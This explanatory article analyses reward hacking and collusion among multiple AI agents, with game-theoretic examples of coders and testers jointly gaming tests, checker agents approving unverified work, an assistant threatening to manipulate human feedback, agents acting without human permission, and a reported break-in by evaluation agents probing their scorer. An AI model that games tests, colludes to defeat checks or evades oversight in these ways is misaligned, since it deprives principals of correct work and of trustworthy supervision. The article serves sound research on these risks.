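# Collusion and common exploitation among AI agents that optimise a shared or misspecified reward

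## Rewards, misspecified rewards and groups of agents

Common exploitation occurs when several AI agents exploit the same flaw in the reward their designers use to train or score them. The agents may each find the flaw alone, copy the exploit from one another, or carry out a scheme that needs more than one of them. Some of these cases count as collusion. The subject lies between two older fields. Research on reward hacking studies agents that optimise a score that only roughly matches what their designers want. Research on multi-agent learning studies how several agents come to act well together, and its standard model takes the score as given. One reason to study the subject is a July 2026 incident in which about 700 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that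 the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a system that observes part of its surroundings and acts on them, usually repeatedly. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed so far to its next action, or to probabilities over its available actions. A reward is a number that scores what happened. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm lets the agent act, records the rewards and adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot earns positive reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

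The algorithm tries to raise the expected return, J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. One of the simplest methods, REINFORCE, runs the policy, adds up the return G that followed each action, and then shifts the policy's parameters ψ:

ψ ← ψ + α γᵗ G ∇log π(a|s)

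The gradient term points towards parameters that make action a more likely in situation s, and α sets the size of the step. The update depends on how large G was, regardless of how the agent obtained it.

The policy usually takes no reward as input. Amato (2024) stresses in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the learning algorithm uses rewards to compare policies, and that the agent can keep operating where there are none. So an agent that learned a bad behaviour in training can show it later, even when there is no reward.

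For an agent built on a large language model, the observation is the prompt and the conversation so far, the action is the text it produces, and ψ is the model's weights. Such an agent's behaviour can also change within a run, while the weights stay fixed, when a person or program changes what the model reads. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) calls this context adaptation. Some methods keep an external memory that accumulates strategies and lessons from earlier successes and failures.

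Researchers dispute whether a model in this situation follows a reward. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave a model a numerical score after each answer, then prompted it again with all its earlier answers and scores. The answers improved as the record grew, which they interpreted as in-context reinforcement learning. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested this interpretation with six models on four benchmarks. They flipped, randomised or removed the scores, and the improvement curve barely changed, even when they instructed the models to reason about the rewards. They concluded that the models learn mostly from the examples and only slightly from the scores. Song and colleagues had also seen improvement when the model supplied its own scores, which is consistent with this conclusion.

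Feedback in the context can still be harmful. Kwon and colleagues tested attempts paired with rewards, and feedback in words can carry much more information than a number. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave coding models the results of deliberately wrong tests. In one case, a problem had four public tests, two of them wrong, and 16 correct hidden tests. The model's first program passed every correct test. The environment then reported that the program had failed one of the wrong tests. The model rewrote the program to pass that test, and the new version failed most of the hidden tests. Chen and colleagues found this behaviour, which researchers call in-context reward hacking, in both open-weight and proprietary models.

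The two routes also differ in how long their effects last. A weight update affects every later run of the model, while what an agent learns from its context is lost when the run ends unless something stores it. Stored information can also reach agents that never received the original feedback.

### Reward hacking

The intended objective is what the designers want the agents to achieve. They can seldom write it down as a number. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of recommender systems, where engineers optimise clicks or watch time because users' well-being is hard to measure. A misspecified reward, or proxy reward, is one that can rise without serving the intended objective. Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting the gap between the proxy reward and the intended objective.

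The best-known example comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues trained an agent to play it, using the game's score as the reward because they assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

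Pan and colleagues distinguish three ways a proxy reward can be misspecified, which can be illustrated with a traffic controller. The proxy may include the right considerations but weight them wrongly, for instance by giving too little weight to hard acceleration. It may measure a different quantity, such as average speed instead of average commute time. Or it may measure the right quantity over too small an area, such as the highways but not the side streets. They built nine misspecified rewards across four simulated environments, and in five cases optimising the proxy lowered the true reward. In four of those five, the drop came suddenly as the models grew. When the proxy was average speed, small models let a car merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. This sped up traffic on the highway but lengthened the average commute, because the people in the stopped car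 could not continue their journey.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Let J₁ be the expected return under the proxy and J₂ the expected return under the true reward, which stands for the intended objective. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

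J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there is no such pair the proxy is unhackable, and raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return.

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning the attic then has a proxy return of 1 and cleaning the other two rooms has a proxy return of 0, although the true values are 1 and 2, so this proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed plan. It becomes hackable if the robot may act at random, because the proxy and the true reward can then rank two policies in opposite orders. Cleaning the attic on half of all days, and nothing otherwise, has an expected return of 0.5 under both rewards, while cleaning only the kitchen every day has a proxy return of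 0 and a true return of 1.

This is an instance of their main result. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, meaning that every policy earns the same under it, or if both rank all policies in the same order, in which case the proxy has lost nothing. A policy's expected return equals the sum of R(s,a)·F(s,a) over all situations and actions, where F(s,a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in situation s. The expected return under each reward is therefore a linear function of these counts. Unless one of the two functions is flat or both increase in exactly the same direction, some change in the counts raises one return and lowers the other. Where policies can vary continuously, two of them will differ by a small change of this kind.

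Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help. Useful unhackable proxies are guaranteed to exist only when the set of policies is finite. The theorem covers finite environments, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, since a single badly ranked pair of policies is enough to fail it. They add that a hackable reward is far from certain to produce hacking. Some policy can hack almost any misspecified reward, but experiments are needed to tell whether training will find that policy.

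### Several agents and one reward

When a team of agents works for one reward, and each sees only part of the situation, the standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In Amato's notation it is a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

- I is the set of agents, numbered 1 to n, and S the set of states the world can be in.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes up a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ).
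- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that joint action a turns state s into state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- Oᵢ is the set of things agent i can observe, and O gives the probability of each combination of observations.
- H is the number of steps, and γ the discount.

Each agent has its own policy πᵢ, which depends only on hᵢ, the agent's own history of actions and observations. Together the policies form the joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ). If the agents randomise, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities, π₁(a₁|h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ|hₙ). A solution is a joint policy with the highest expected return from the start. The agents can pass information without sending messages, because one agent's action may change what another observes.

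Teams of language models fit this scheme. Amato reports recent work in which an agent's observation is its prompt, its action is its complete response, the horizon is the maximum number of dialogue turns, and all agents receive a joint reward.

R(s, a) is a shared reward, so every agent receives the same score for what the group did together. The tuple contains no term for the intended objective, so the optimal joint policy is the one that is best for R as the designers wrote it. If they wrote R badly, that policy may be the one that exploits the mistake most thoroughly.

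Learning in a team is also less stable than learning alone. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that each agent affects both the environment and how the others learn. An action that used to bring a high reward may stop doing so because a teammate now behaves differently.

A shared reward leaves open who earned it. Working out how much each agent or action contributed is the problem of credit assignment. It arises for a single agent too, when a reward comes long after the action that made it possible, but in a team the contributions of others are mixed in. One old answer is the difference reward: the team's reward minus what the team would have received without the agent in question. If three robots deliver ten parcels, and the other two would have delivered nine without the third, the third robot's credit is 1. A learning method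 from 2018, COMA, keeps the agent in the team and asks how its action compares with what it might have done instead:

Aᵢ(h, a) = Q(h, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′|hᵢ) Q(h, aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)

Here Q is the estimated return of a joint action given all the agents' histories h, a₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions, and the sum runs over every action aᵢ′ that agent i could have taken. The result is positive if the action did better than the agent's average choice. Both methods measure credit using the reward as written, so if that reward is misspecified, accurate credit assignment will identify and reinforce the actions that exploited the flaw.

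Learning settles at an equilibrium, a combination of behaviours in which no agent gains by changing only its own. Agents can reach one by learning in turn, each adapting to the others until none can improve, but Amato cautions that the equilibrium they reach this way may be good or bad. Suppose two robots carry a table and share a reward of 10 if both go left, 4 if both go right and 0 if they split. Going right together is an equilibrium because a robot that switched alone would reduce the reward from 4 to 0, even though both would do better going left. A team can also get stuck in behaviour that its designers never wanted, because "gain" here means a gain in reward.

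### Shared rewards and misspecified rewards

Agents can share a reward or each have their own, and either kind of reward can be correct or misspecified.

| | Correct reward | Misspecified reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Hanabi: the players hold different information and earn one team score, which is the point of the game | StarCraft II battles: the team earns reward for damage, and enemy shields grow back |
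| Private | Go: each side's reward is for winning the game | PAIRED: agents in different roles have different rewards, based on an imperfect measure of how much one of them has left to learn |

Hanabi is a card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. Language-model agents with no training for the game reach about half the score of the strongest methods, according to Amato. The score measures what it should, so their low scores reflect poor play.

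A StarCraft II benchmark for teams of agents rewarded damage to the enemy's hit points or shields. One of the game's races has shields that regenerate. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work, told Dharna and colleagues that the trained agents repeatedly let these enemies recover and then damaged them again, when they could have finished them off. The agents earned more reward this way but did not win the battles.

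PAIRED, a training method that Dennis and colleagues published in 2020, fits its cell less neatly. One agent generates practice tasks and two others, the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt them. The generator and the antagonist earn more the further the antagonist outscores the protagonist. The protagonist earns more as that gap closes. The rewards therefore differ by role, but two of the three agents have the same objective. The gap is a proxy for regret, the difference between the best possible performance and the protagonist's. When the researchers tried the method on a simulated robot, the generator chose the physical forces that acted on it. The generator apparently told the two players apart, and made the task harder for the protagonist and easier for the antagonist. The gap widened, but it no longer measured what the protagonist had left to learn. The researchers never fully established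 how the generator distinguished the players.

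## What counts as collusion and what does not

In PAIRED, the generator made tasks easier for the antagonist, and both earned more as a result. Whether that is collusion depends on the definition, and researchers disagree on it. Some definitions require secrecy, some require communication, and some require only unwanted cooperation. The choice of definition matters in practice because cutting off communication can stop a scheme that agents have to arrange between them, but it will not stop each of them from finding the same bug.

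### Four kinds of case

Suppose a company scores its coding agents by how many tests their programs pass, and its scoring script wrongly counts a missing test as a pass. Several agents could exploit this flaw in four ways:

- **Parallel exploitation.** Two agents, in separate runs, each discover that deleting a failing test raises the score.
- **Copied exploitation.** Another agent reads the log of one of these runs and then deletes its own failing tests.
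- **Joint exploitation.** Two teammates each keep a copy of the tests, and the script treats a test as missing only if both copies are gone. The exploit works only if both agents delete their copies.
- **Collusion.** One agent asks to delete a test, and an agent whose job is to refuse improper deletions approves it, because both gain from the higher score.

Collusion here means cooperation between agents against the interest of their principal, the person or organisation they work for, when the designers intended the agents to act independently or to check each other. It often takes the form of a joint exploit, in which agents together take advantage of a flaw in their reward. A joint exploit counts as collusion when one agent approves another's work that it was supposed to check, but not when the agents are teammates who were supposed to work together.

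### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition. It sorts multi-agent failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' objectives agree.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same objective but fail to align their behaviour. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

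Conflict occurs when agents with partly different objectives reach an outcome that some of them could improve on without making others worse off. In GovSim, a benchmark where language models share resources such as a fishing lake, even the most advanced models prevented collapse only 54 percent of the time.

Collusion is cooperation where people do not want it, whatever the agents' objectives. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems become more capable, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse.

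A team with a misspecified shared reward fits this scheme awkwardly, because its designers want the agents to cooperate, but in a different way. Hammond and colleagues include such teams by extending collusion to agents whose interests complement each other but who are "jointly misaligned". Under that definition, the two teammates who delete their copies of a test are colluding. The narrower definition separates them from the corrupt approver because the remedies differ. The teammates need a better reward, while in the approver's case designers must also consider who should do the checking.

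### Explicit and tacit collusion

Economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they do not. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes an explicit case. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds and could send each other messages. Cartels formed even though the prompts explained only how to send messages.

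Tacit collusion can arise because the parties meet repeatedly. Suppose two shops each earn 10 a week if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge a low one. A shop that undercuts the other earns 15 that week, and a shop that charges the high price alone earns 2. Suppose also that each shop keeps its price high until the other undercuts it, and then charges the low price for good. If each shop discounts future earnings by a factor of γ per week, keeping the price high is worth 10/(1 − γ), while undercutting is worth 15 + 6γ/(1 − γ). When γ is 5/9 or more, keeping the price high is worth at least as much as undercutting, so the high price is an equilibrium even though neither shop has proposed anything to the other.

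The line between the two kinds is harder to draw for AI agents. Hammond and colleagues point out that two agents' decisions can become correlated through explicit communication or through a common cause, such as the training they share. Published definitions draw the line in different places:

- *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) requires secret collaboration, but counts observation and imitation as tacit forms of it.
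- *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) also requires secrecy, but accepts coordination that emerges from shared incentives.
- *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* separates tacit coordination, cartels that negotiate in plain language, and collusion through messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

If the definitions are read broadly, copied exploitation counts as collusion under the wording on imitation, and parallel exploitation counts under the wording on shared incentives. The survey lists how to distinguish collusion from legitimate cooperation as an open research priority.

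### Three tests

Three questions separate most of the cases.

1. **The solo test: would the agent do it alone?** If it would exploit the flaw without seeing or relying on the other agent, this is parallel exploitation.
2. **The partner test: does the exploit fail if the other agent does not play its part?** If it does, this is joint exploitation. The other agent's "part" must be something beyond its ordinary job, since otherwise almost anything an agent does in a group would qualify.
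3. **The role test: did the designers intend the agents to act independently or to check each other?** If they did, a joint exploit that harms the principal is collusion.

An agent has copied an exploit if it would not have exploited the flaw alone but can continue without the other agent once it knows how. In PAIRED, the antagonist only had to do its job of solving its tasks as well as it could. The generator gamed the measure by itself, so its behaviour fails the partner test and is reward hacking by one agent, even though another agent benefited.

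The solo and partner tests are counterfactual, so the most direct way to apply them is to rerun the system with one agent removed or replaced.

| Case | Would do it alone? | Needs the other's part? | Independent or checking? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a model hit the same bug | Yes | No | Varies | Parallel exploitation |
| A coder copies a colleague's shortcut | No | No | Usually not | Copied exploitation |
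| A programmer and a tester gain from weak tests | No | Yes | Yes | Collusion |
| Pricing programs keep prices high | No | Yes | Yes | Tacit collusion, against customers |
| An agent manipulates what another learns | Yes | No | Yes | Manipulation |

### Hard cases

Two copies of a model have the same weights, so if one exploits a bug, the other probably will too. Neither is helping the other, and Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures of similar systems separately from collusion. A company that uses the second copy to check the first copy's answers may still lose a safeguard, because it is in effect asking the same model twice.

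The coder who copies a shortcut depends on the colleague only for the idea. The shortcut still earns the coder reward even if the colleague later goes back to honest work. This would become collusion if the coder also reviewed the colleague's work and approved the shortcut on the understanding that the colleague would do the same in return.

It is harder to tell whether the programmer and the tester are colluding, because each may seem to be just doing its own job badly. Suppose they share a reward of 10 if the program passes the tests, or 12 if it passes early. A careful program is late but passes any test, while a hasty one is early but passes only weak tests. They start with careful work and strict tests, and earn 10. They still earn 10 if only the tester relaxes, but nothing if only the programmer hurries. If both change, they earn 12 and the principal gets a faulty program. Neither gains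 by going back alone, because strict tests would cut the reward to 0 and careful work would cut it to 10. They can reach this outcome without exchanging messages, so the collusion can be tacit.

This example also meets a formal definition that Foxabbott and colleagues proposed in 2023, and that Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, restate. Let Uᵢ(π) be agent i's expected utility under the joint policy π. A joint policy π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if

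Uᵢ(π′) > Uᵢ(π) for every colluder i, and Uⱼ(π′) < Uⱼ(π) for every victim j,

with at least two colluders and at least one victim. It is strongly collusive if, in addition, both π and π′ are equilibria. With the principal as the victim, hasty work and weak tests are strongly collusive relative to careful work and strict tests.

Pricing programs that keep prices high without exchanging messages pass the partner test if each program's high price is profitable only while the other keeps its price high too. But they fit the narrower definition badly, because the sellers who use them gain while customers lose. If the reward is profit and the sellers want profit, the reward is correctly specified from their point of view. The case would change if one company ran both programs and wanted them to compete.

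High prices alone do not prove collusion either. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) study two sellers who delegate pricing to the same pre-trained model, which may have its own bias. If that bias alone makes both copies set high prices, the solo test points to parallel behaviour. Programs can also react to each other without colluding. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million, with no obvious benefit to either seller.

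The last case involves agents that learn their reward from people. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, pointed out that one agent may manipulate a human in order to change what another agent learns its reward to be. They illustrate this with two teams, each made up of a human and an AI assistant, that produce two types of vaccine. Team j's reward is

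Rⱼ = θⱼN₁ + (1 − θⱼ)N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each type and θⱼ, between 0 and 1, is the human's preference for the first. Only the human knows θⱼ, so the assistant must infer it from what the human does. The assistants can make 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines, and the best response of the human on the other team is to give in and provide no truthful feedback. That human's assistant then cannot learn the right reward.

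The second assistant only does its ordinary job of learning from its human, so this is not joint exploitation. In effect, the first assistant creates a flaw in the second one's reward. Ward (2022), in a longer account under the same title, gives a further reason not to call this cooperation. He defines an incentive to manipulate as an incentive to influence another player's action in a way that leaves that player worse off, and an incentive to cooperate as one to influence it in a way that leaves the player better off.

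As a remedy, Ward and colleagues propose having the assistants assume that humans want similar things. Suppose the two humans state opposite preferences, so that one θ is above 1/2 and the other below, and the assistants assume that the two values differ by less than 1/18. Both values must then lie between 4/9 and 5/9. Ninety vaccines of a human's favourite type are worth less than 90 × 5/9 = 50 to that human, and 50 of each type are worth exactly 50, so the mixed batch is better. The first assistant now needs the information in the other human's honest answer, and a threat would destroy that information.

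Rohin Shah objected that this is temporary at best, because once the assistant has learned its reward, it no longer needs the honest answer and can start manipulating. He was also wary of building in an assumption that may be false. Ward conceded both points and was unsure whether he endorsed the assumption, but he thought it was the right type of solution. He suggested that assistants that stay uncertain for longer might help.

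### Does collusion need intent or agreement?

Foxabbott and colleagues started from the common view that collusion has three components: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit to the colluders at someone else's expense. They kept only the third, because they argued that the harm is there whether or not the agents act in secret, and they did not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions. A legal paper, *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), likewise warns that it may be impossible to attribute intent, in the traditional sense, to an AI agent.

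Some experiments provide evidence that looks like intent. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered language-model agents secret tools for colluding in two games. The agents used the tools when doing so gave them an advantage, even when the tools were described as unfair and harmful to others. But a definition that required such evidence would exclude agents that never state their reasons.

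The alternative is a behavioural definition, which considers only what the agents do and what results. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion as agents cooperating in an undesired manner. Researchers can turn such definitions into measurements, as *Colosseum* (2026) does with a score based on regret. Behavioural definitions also cover coordination that agents learn without discussing it. In one environment where Rose and colleagues tested their detectors, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so anyone looking for an explicit agreement would have missed nearly all of them. This argument holds only if the silent episodes were collusive, however, which is the point in dispute.

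Rose and colleagues think that Foxabbott and colleagues' definition reintroduces intention, because it gives every agent a utility and language models may not have coherent ones. They also think it is a mistake to look for victims only among the agents. In the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face suffered a loss but no agent did. The objection about utilities is weaker where designers wrote a reward, since U can stand for that reward whatever the agents want.

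Their own definition requires communication within the group, harmful actions by all its members, and a causal link, meaning that an agent would not have acted this way without the communication. They count watching another agent's past actions as communication. Without communication, they say, agents are merely coordinating or cooperating. In practice they drop the causal requirement, because researchers cannot always rerun a system with a message removed. That makes the definition easier to apply, but two agents that exchanged harmless messages and then each found the same bug could count as colluding.

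The main argument against behavioural definitions is that they can label separate reactions to a bad rule as collusion. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. Luo and colleagues studied pairs of agents that accept each other's unverified work, which they call collusion. The rules told each agent to reject work unless it had received the complete log, which was too long to send. But the reward was 10 for each verdict that matched whether the work was correct, and about 87 percent of the work was correct. Accepting therefore earned 8.7 on average and rejecting 1.3, whatever the other agent did. When an ordinary agent was paired with one trained to follow the rule about the log, it still accepted without the log in 69.0 percent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 percent when paired with another ordinary agent. The uncertainty in this difference allows for a moderate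 effect of the partner, but most of the behaviour plainly did not depend on the partner.

Defenders of the behavioural view can reply that the principal has lost the check either way, which is a good reason to measure the pattern but not to treat every instance of it as cooperation. Their better reply is that researchers can observe dependence between agents without knowing their intentions, for example by replacing an agent's partner. Collusion then requires the agents' actions to depend on one another, but not intent or agreement. By this standard, Luo and colleagues mostly observed parallel exploitation by agents that were supposed to check each other. The programmer and the tester in the example, by contrast, would be colluding even if neither had any notion of a scheme.

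Replacing an agent's partner late can make collusion look like parallel exploitation, because agents that no longer depend on each other may still have learned the behaviour together. According to Luo and colleagues, Cahyono (2026) found that agents kept accepting unverified work after the incentive had gone and a new partner had arrived. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing the agents differently starting with the first episode, before the habit had formed.

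## How joint exploitation differs from reward hacking by one agent

A sceptic could accept all these distinctions and still doubt that joint exploitation is a separate problem. On this view, a team with a shared reward is a single agent whose policy is the team's joint policy and whose actions are the team's joint actions. The reward is the same, so the best policy and the exploits are the same too. Whatever researchers know about reward hacking by one agent should then apply to teams.

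Several agents may exploit a reward differently from a single agent, even though the reward and the optimum are the same. Which exploits occur also depends on what each agent can see, how the agents learn, and how people test and supervise them.

### Where the objection is right

A single agent with the tools and information of two could carry out any exploit that the two could carry out together. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves a version of this for teams whose members all run on the same language model and differ only in their instructions and tools. One copy of the model, playing each role in turn within a single conversation, produces the same transcripts as the team, with the same probabilities, if three conditions hold: the tools always give the same result for the same input, the choice of who goes next depends only on the visible history and the tools'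 outputs, and the model either makes no random choices or makes the same ones in both systems. The transcripts match because both systems give the model the same text at every step. On seven benchmarks, the single agent performed about as well as the teams and cost less to run.

A joint policy that earns the highest reward the team can get is an equilibrium, because no member can raise the reward by changing only its own behaviour. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) credits this observation to Marschak and Radner in 1972. So if the highest-reward policy under a misspecified reward is an exploit, no agent gains by abandoning it alone.

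The converse is false, as the example of the two robots carrying a table shows. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) gives a two-agent example in which the gap between a poor equilibrium and the optimum can be arbitrarily large. A single agent that controlled both actions could escape the poor equilibrium by changing them together.

The proof about language models also assumes that the model reads the whole history in every role it plays. When each agent acts only on its own history, as in the team model that Amato describes, a single conversation no longer reproduces what the agents do.

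### A coder and a tester

Suppose a coder and a tester share a reward of 1 if the program passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Neither sees the other's work before finishing its own. The coder can write honest code, or a program that always returns the same false answer. The tester can write strict tests, or tests that accept only that false answer. Their average rewards are:

| | Strict tests | Tests keyed to the false answer |
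|---|---|---|
| Honest code | 0.6 | 0 |
| Fixed false answer | 0 | 1 |

Both matched pairs are equilibria. If both agents work honestly and one switches to the exploit, the reward falls from 0.6 to 0. If both exploit the reward and one returns to honest work, it falls from 1 to 0. So neither agent can start the exploit by itself. In the earlier example of a programmer and a tester, by contrast, the tester could relax without losing reward and wait for the programmer to follow.

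Now let q be the chance that the other agent exploits the reward. Exploiting earns q on average, and honest work earns 0.6(1 − q). Exploiting pays more when

q > 0.6(1 − q), which means q > 0.6/1.6 = 0.375.

A single agent doing both jobs faces no such threshold. It can try the false answer and the matching tests together, and it earns 1 instead of 0.6 the first time it does. The team has the same optimum but is less likely to find it by chance.

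This protection disappears if the tester can read the program first. Once the program contains the false answer, strict tests earn 0 and matching tests earn 1. The coder can then start the exploit alone, because the tester's best response is to write matching tests. In a related case, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Code-A1* that a single model trained to write both code and tests will write trivial tests if it can see the code, because the reward for passing code makes up for the penalty for weak testing. They call this self-collusion, and avoid it by training two models with opposing rewards.

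Researchers in multi-agent learning call the difficulty of reaching the better equilibrium "relative overgeneralisation". *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) defines it as a preference for a worse equilibrium because each agent's action in it earns more when the other agents act arbitrarily. The same thing happens here if the partner is usually honest. If the partner tries the exploit in one run out of ten, exploiting earns 0.1 on average and honest work earns 0.54, so training reinforces honest work.

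Researchers normally treat this as a defect, because it stops teams from learning to cooperate well. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to correct it, which samples possible next states and learns from those with the highest estimated value. A coder that judged each action by its best possible outcome would value the false answer at 1 and honest code at 0.6. Better methods for learning to cooperate may therefore also make joint exploits easier to find.

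### Why copies pass the threshold more easily

Suppose two agents each receive a reward of 1 if both use an exploit, 0.6 if both work honestly, and 0 if they choose differently. If each tries the exploit in 20 percent of its runs, independently of the other, the expected reward is 0.2 for exploiting and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for honest work, so the exploit should disappear.

But the 20 percent may be spread unevenly across tasks. Perhaps a third of the tasks have an answer format that makes one false answer obvious, and the model tries the exploit 60 percent of the time on those tasks and never on the others. If both agents are copies of this model, they try the exploit on the same tasks, each 60 percent of the time. On those tasks, exploiting earns 0.6 and honest work earns only 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so training will reinforce the exploit. If the agents were different models that responded to unrelated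 features of the tasks, then on the tasks where one tried the exploit, the other would still try it only 20 percent of the time.

Copies are also more likely to choose the same false answer. If each agent picks at random from ten equally plausible false answers, their choices match only a tenth of the time. Exploiting then earns q/10, and the threshold rises from 0.375 to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. If the same answer stands out to both agents, the threshold stays at 0.375. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this idea to study when models, including models that differ from each other, make matching choices without communicating.

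### Agents that pass alone and fail together

Designers who test one agent at a time can miss a joint exploit. Skalse and colleagues define hackability relative to a set of policies, and a team has more policies available than any of its members. Suppose the principal wants a correct program that has passed strict tests, and strict tests pass only correct programs. Honest code with strict tests has a true return of 0.6, and every other combination has a true return of 0. If only one agent departs from honest work, the proxy and true returns fall by the same amount, so the reward is unhackable when only one agent can change. If both can change, they can raise the proxy return from 0.6 to 1 while the true return falls to 0.

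Few published evaluations cover groups of agents. In August 2026, Anderson (*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*) looked at system cards, where developers report tests of their models. Apart from some basic tests of group capabilities for one Claude model, he found only one multi-agent evaluation, a competitive business simulation.

Other properties can hold for each agent but fail for the group. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people oversee it, correct it or switch it off. In the paper's model, an agent can act, wait for a human to decide, or switch itself off. It is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as the other options. Waiting lets the human block a harmful action, but the human sometimes makes mistakes. If the agent's belief about the value of its action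 is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is corrigible when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β, where β measures how error-prone the human is.

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the failure with two agents that each run an advertising campaign for the same firm. The agents receive the same payoff, but each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60, and the payoff is the average of their values, weighted by budget share. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit for waiting is 0.5, so each agent is corrigible alone. If the second agent is off, the first expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting.

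If the second agent waits, the first expects 0.41 from acting and 0.39 from waiting, because the human might then run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. If the first agent acts, the second expects 0.10 from acting and 0.03 from waiting. The only equilibrium without random choices is for both to act without permission. The agents do not behave like one agent despite their common payoff, because they disagree about what that payoff will be.

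The failure does not occur when the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values. The other agent's choice then does not affect the preference for waiting, so corrigible agents form a corrigible group. Small departures from this sum can break the guarantee. If acting together adds a bonus of 0.15, an agent whose own action has a mean value of 0.4 should act when the other does, because 0.55 is above the limit. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues used two national cyber-defence systems that receive 6 each if both wait and 3 each if both act. Both outcomes are equilibria, as with the coder and the tester, and acting is the better choice once the chance that the other system acts exceeds two thirds. These are small models in which agents choose at the same time, with fixed beliefs and no communication. They show that a group can fail in this way even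 when the reward is correct, since the payoff in the advertising example is the human's own.

In experiments for *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents running on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Ten tasks were consulting projects based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In one, the agents had to raise a regional bank's profits, a problem that a real lender had solved through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were software projects: a news recommender, for which misinformation attracted more views, and a system that decided which patients to treat for sepsis, where treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

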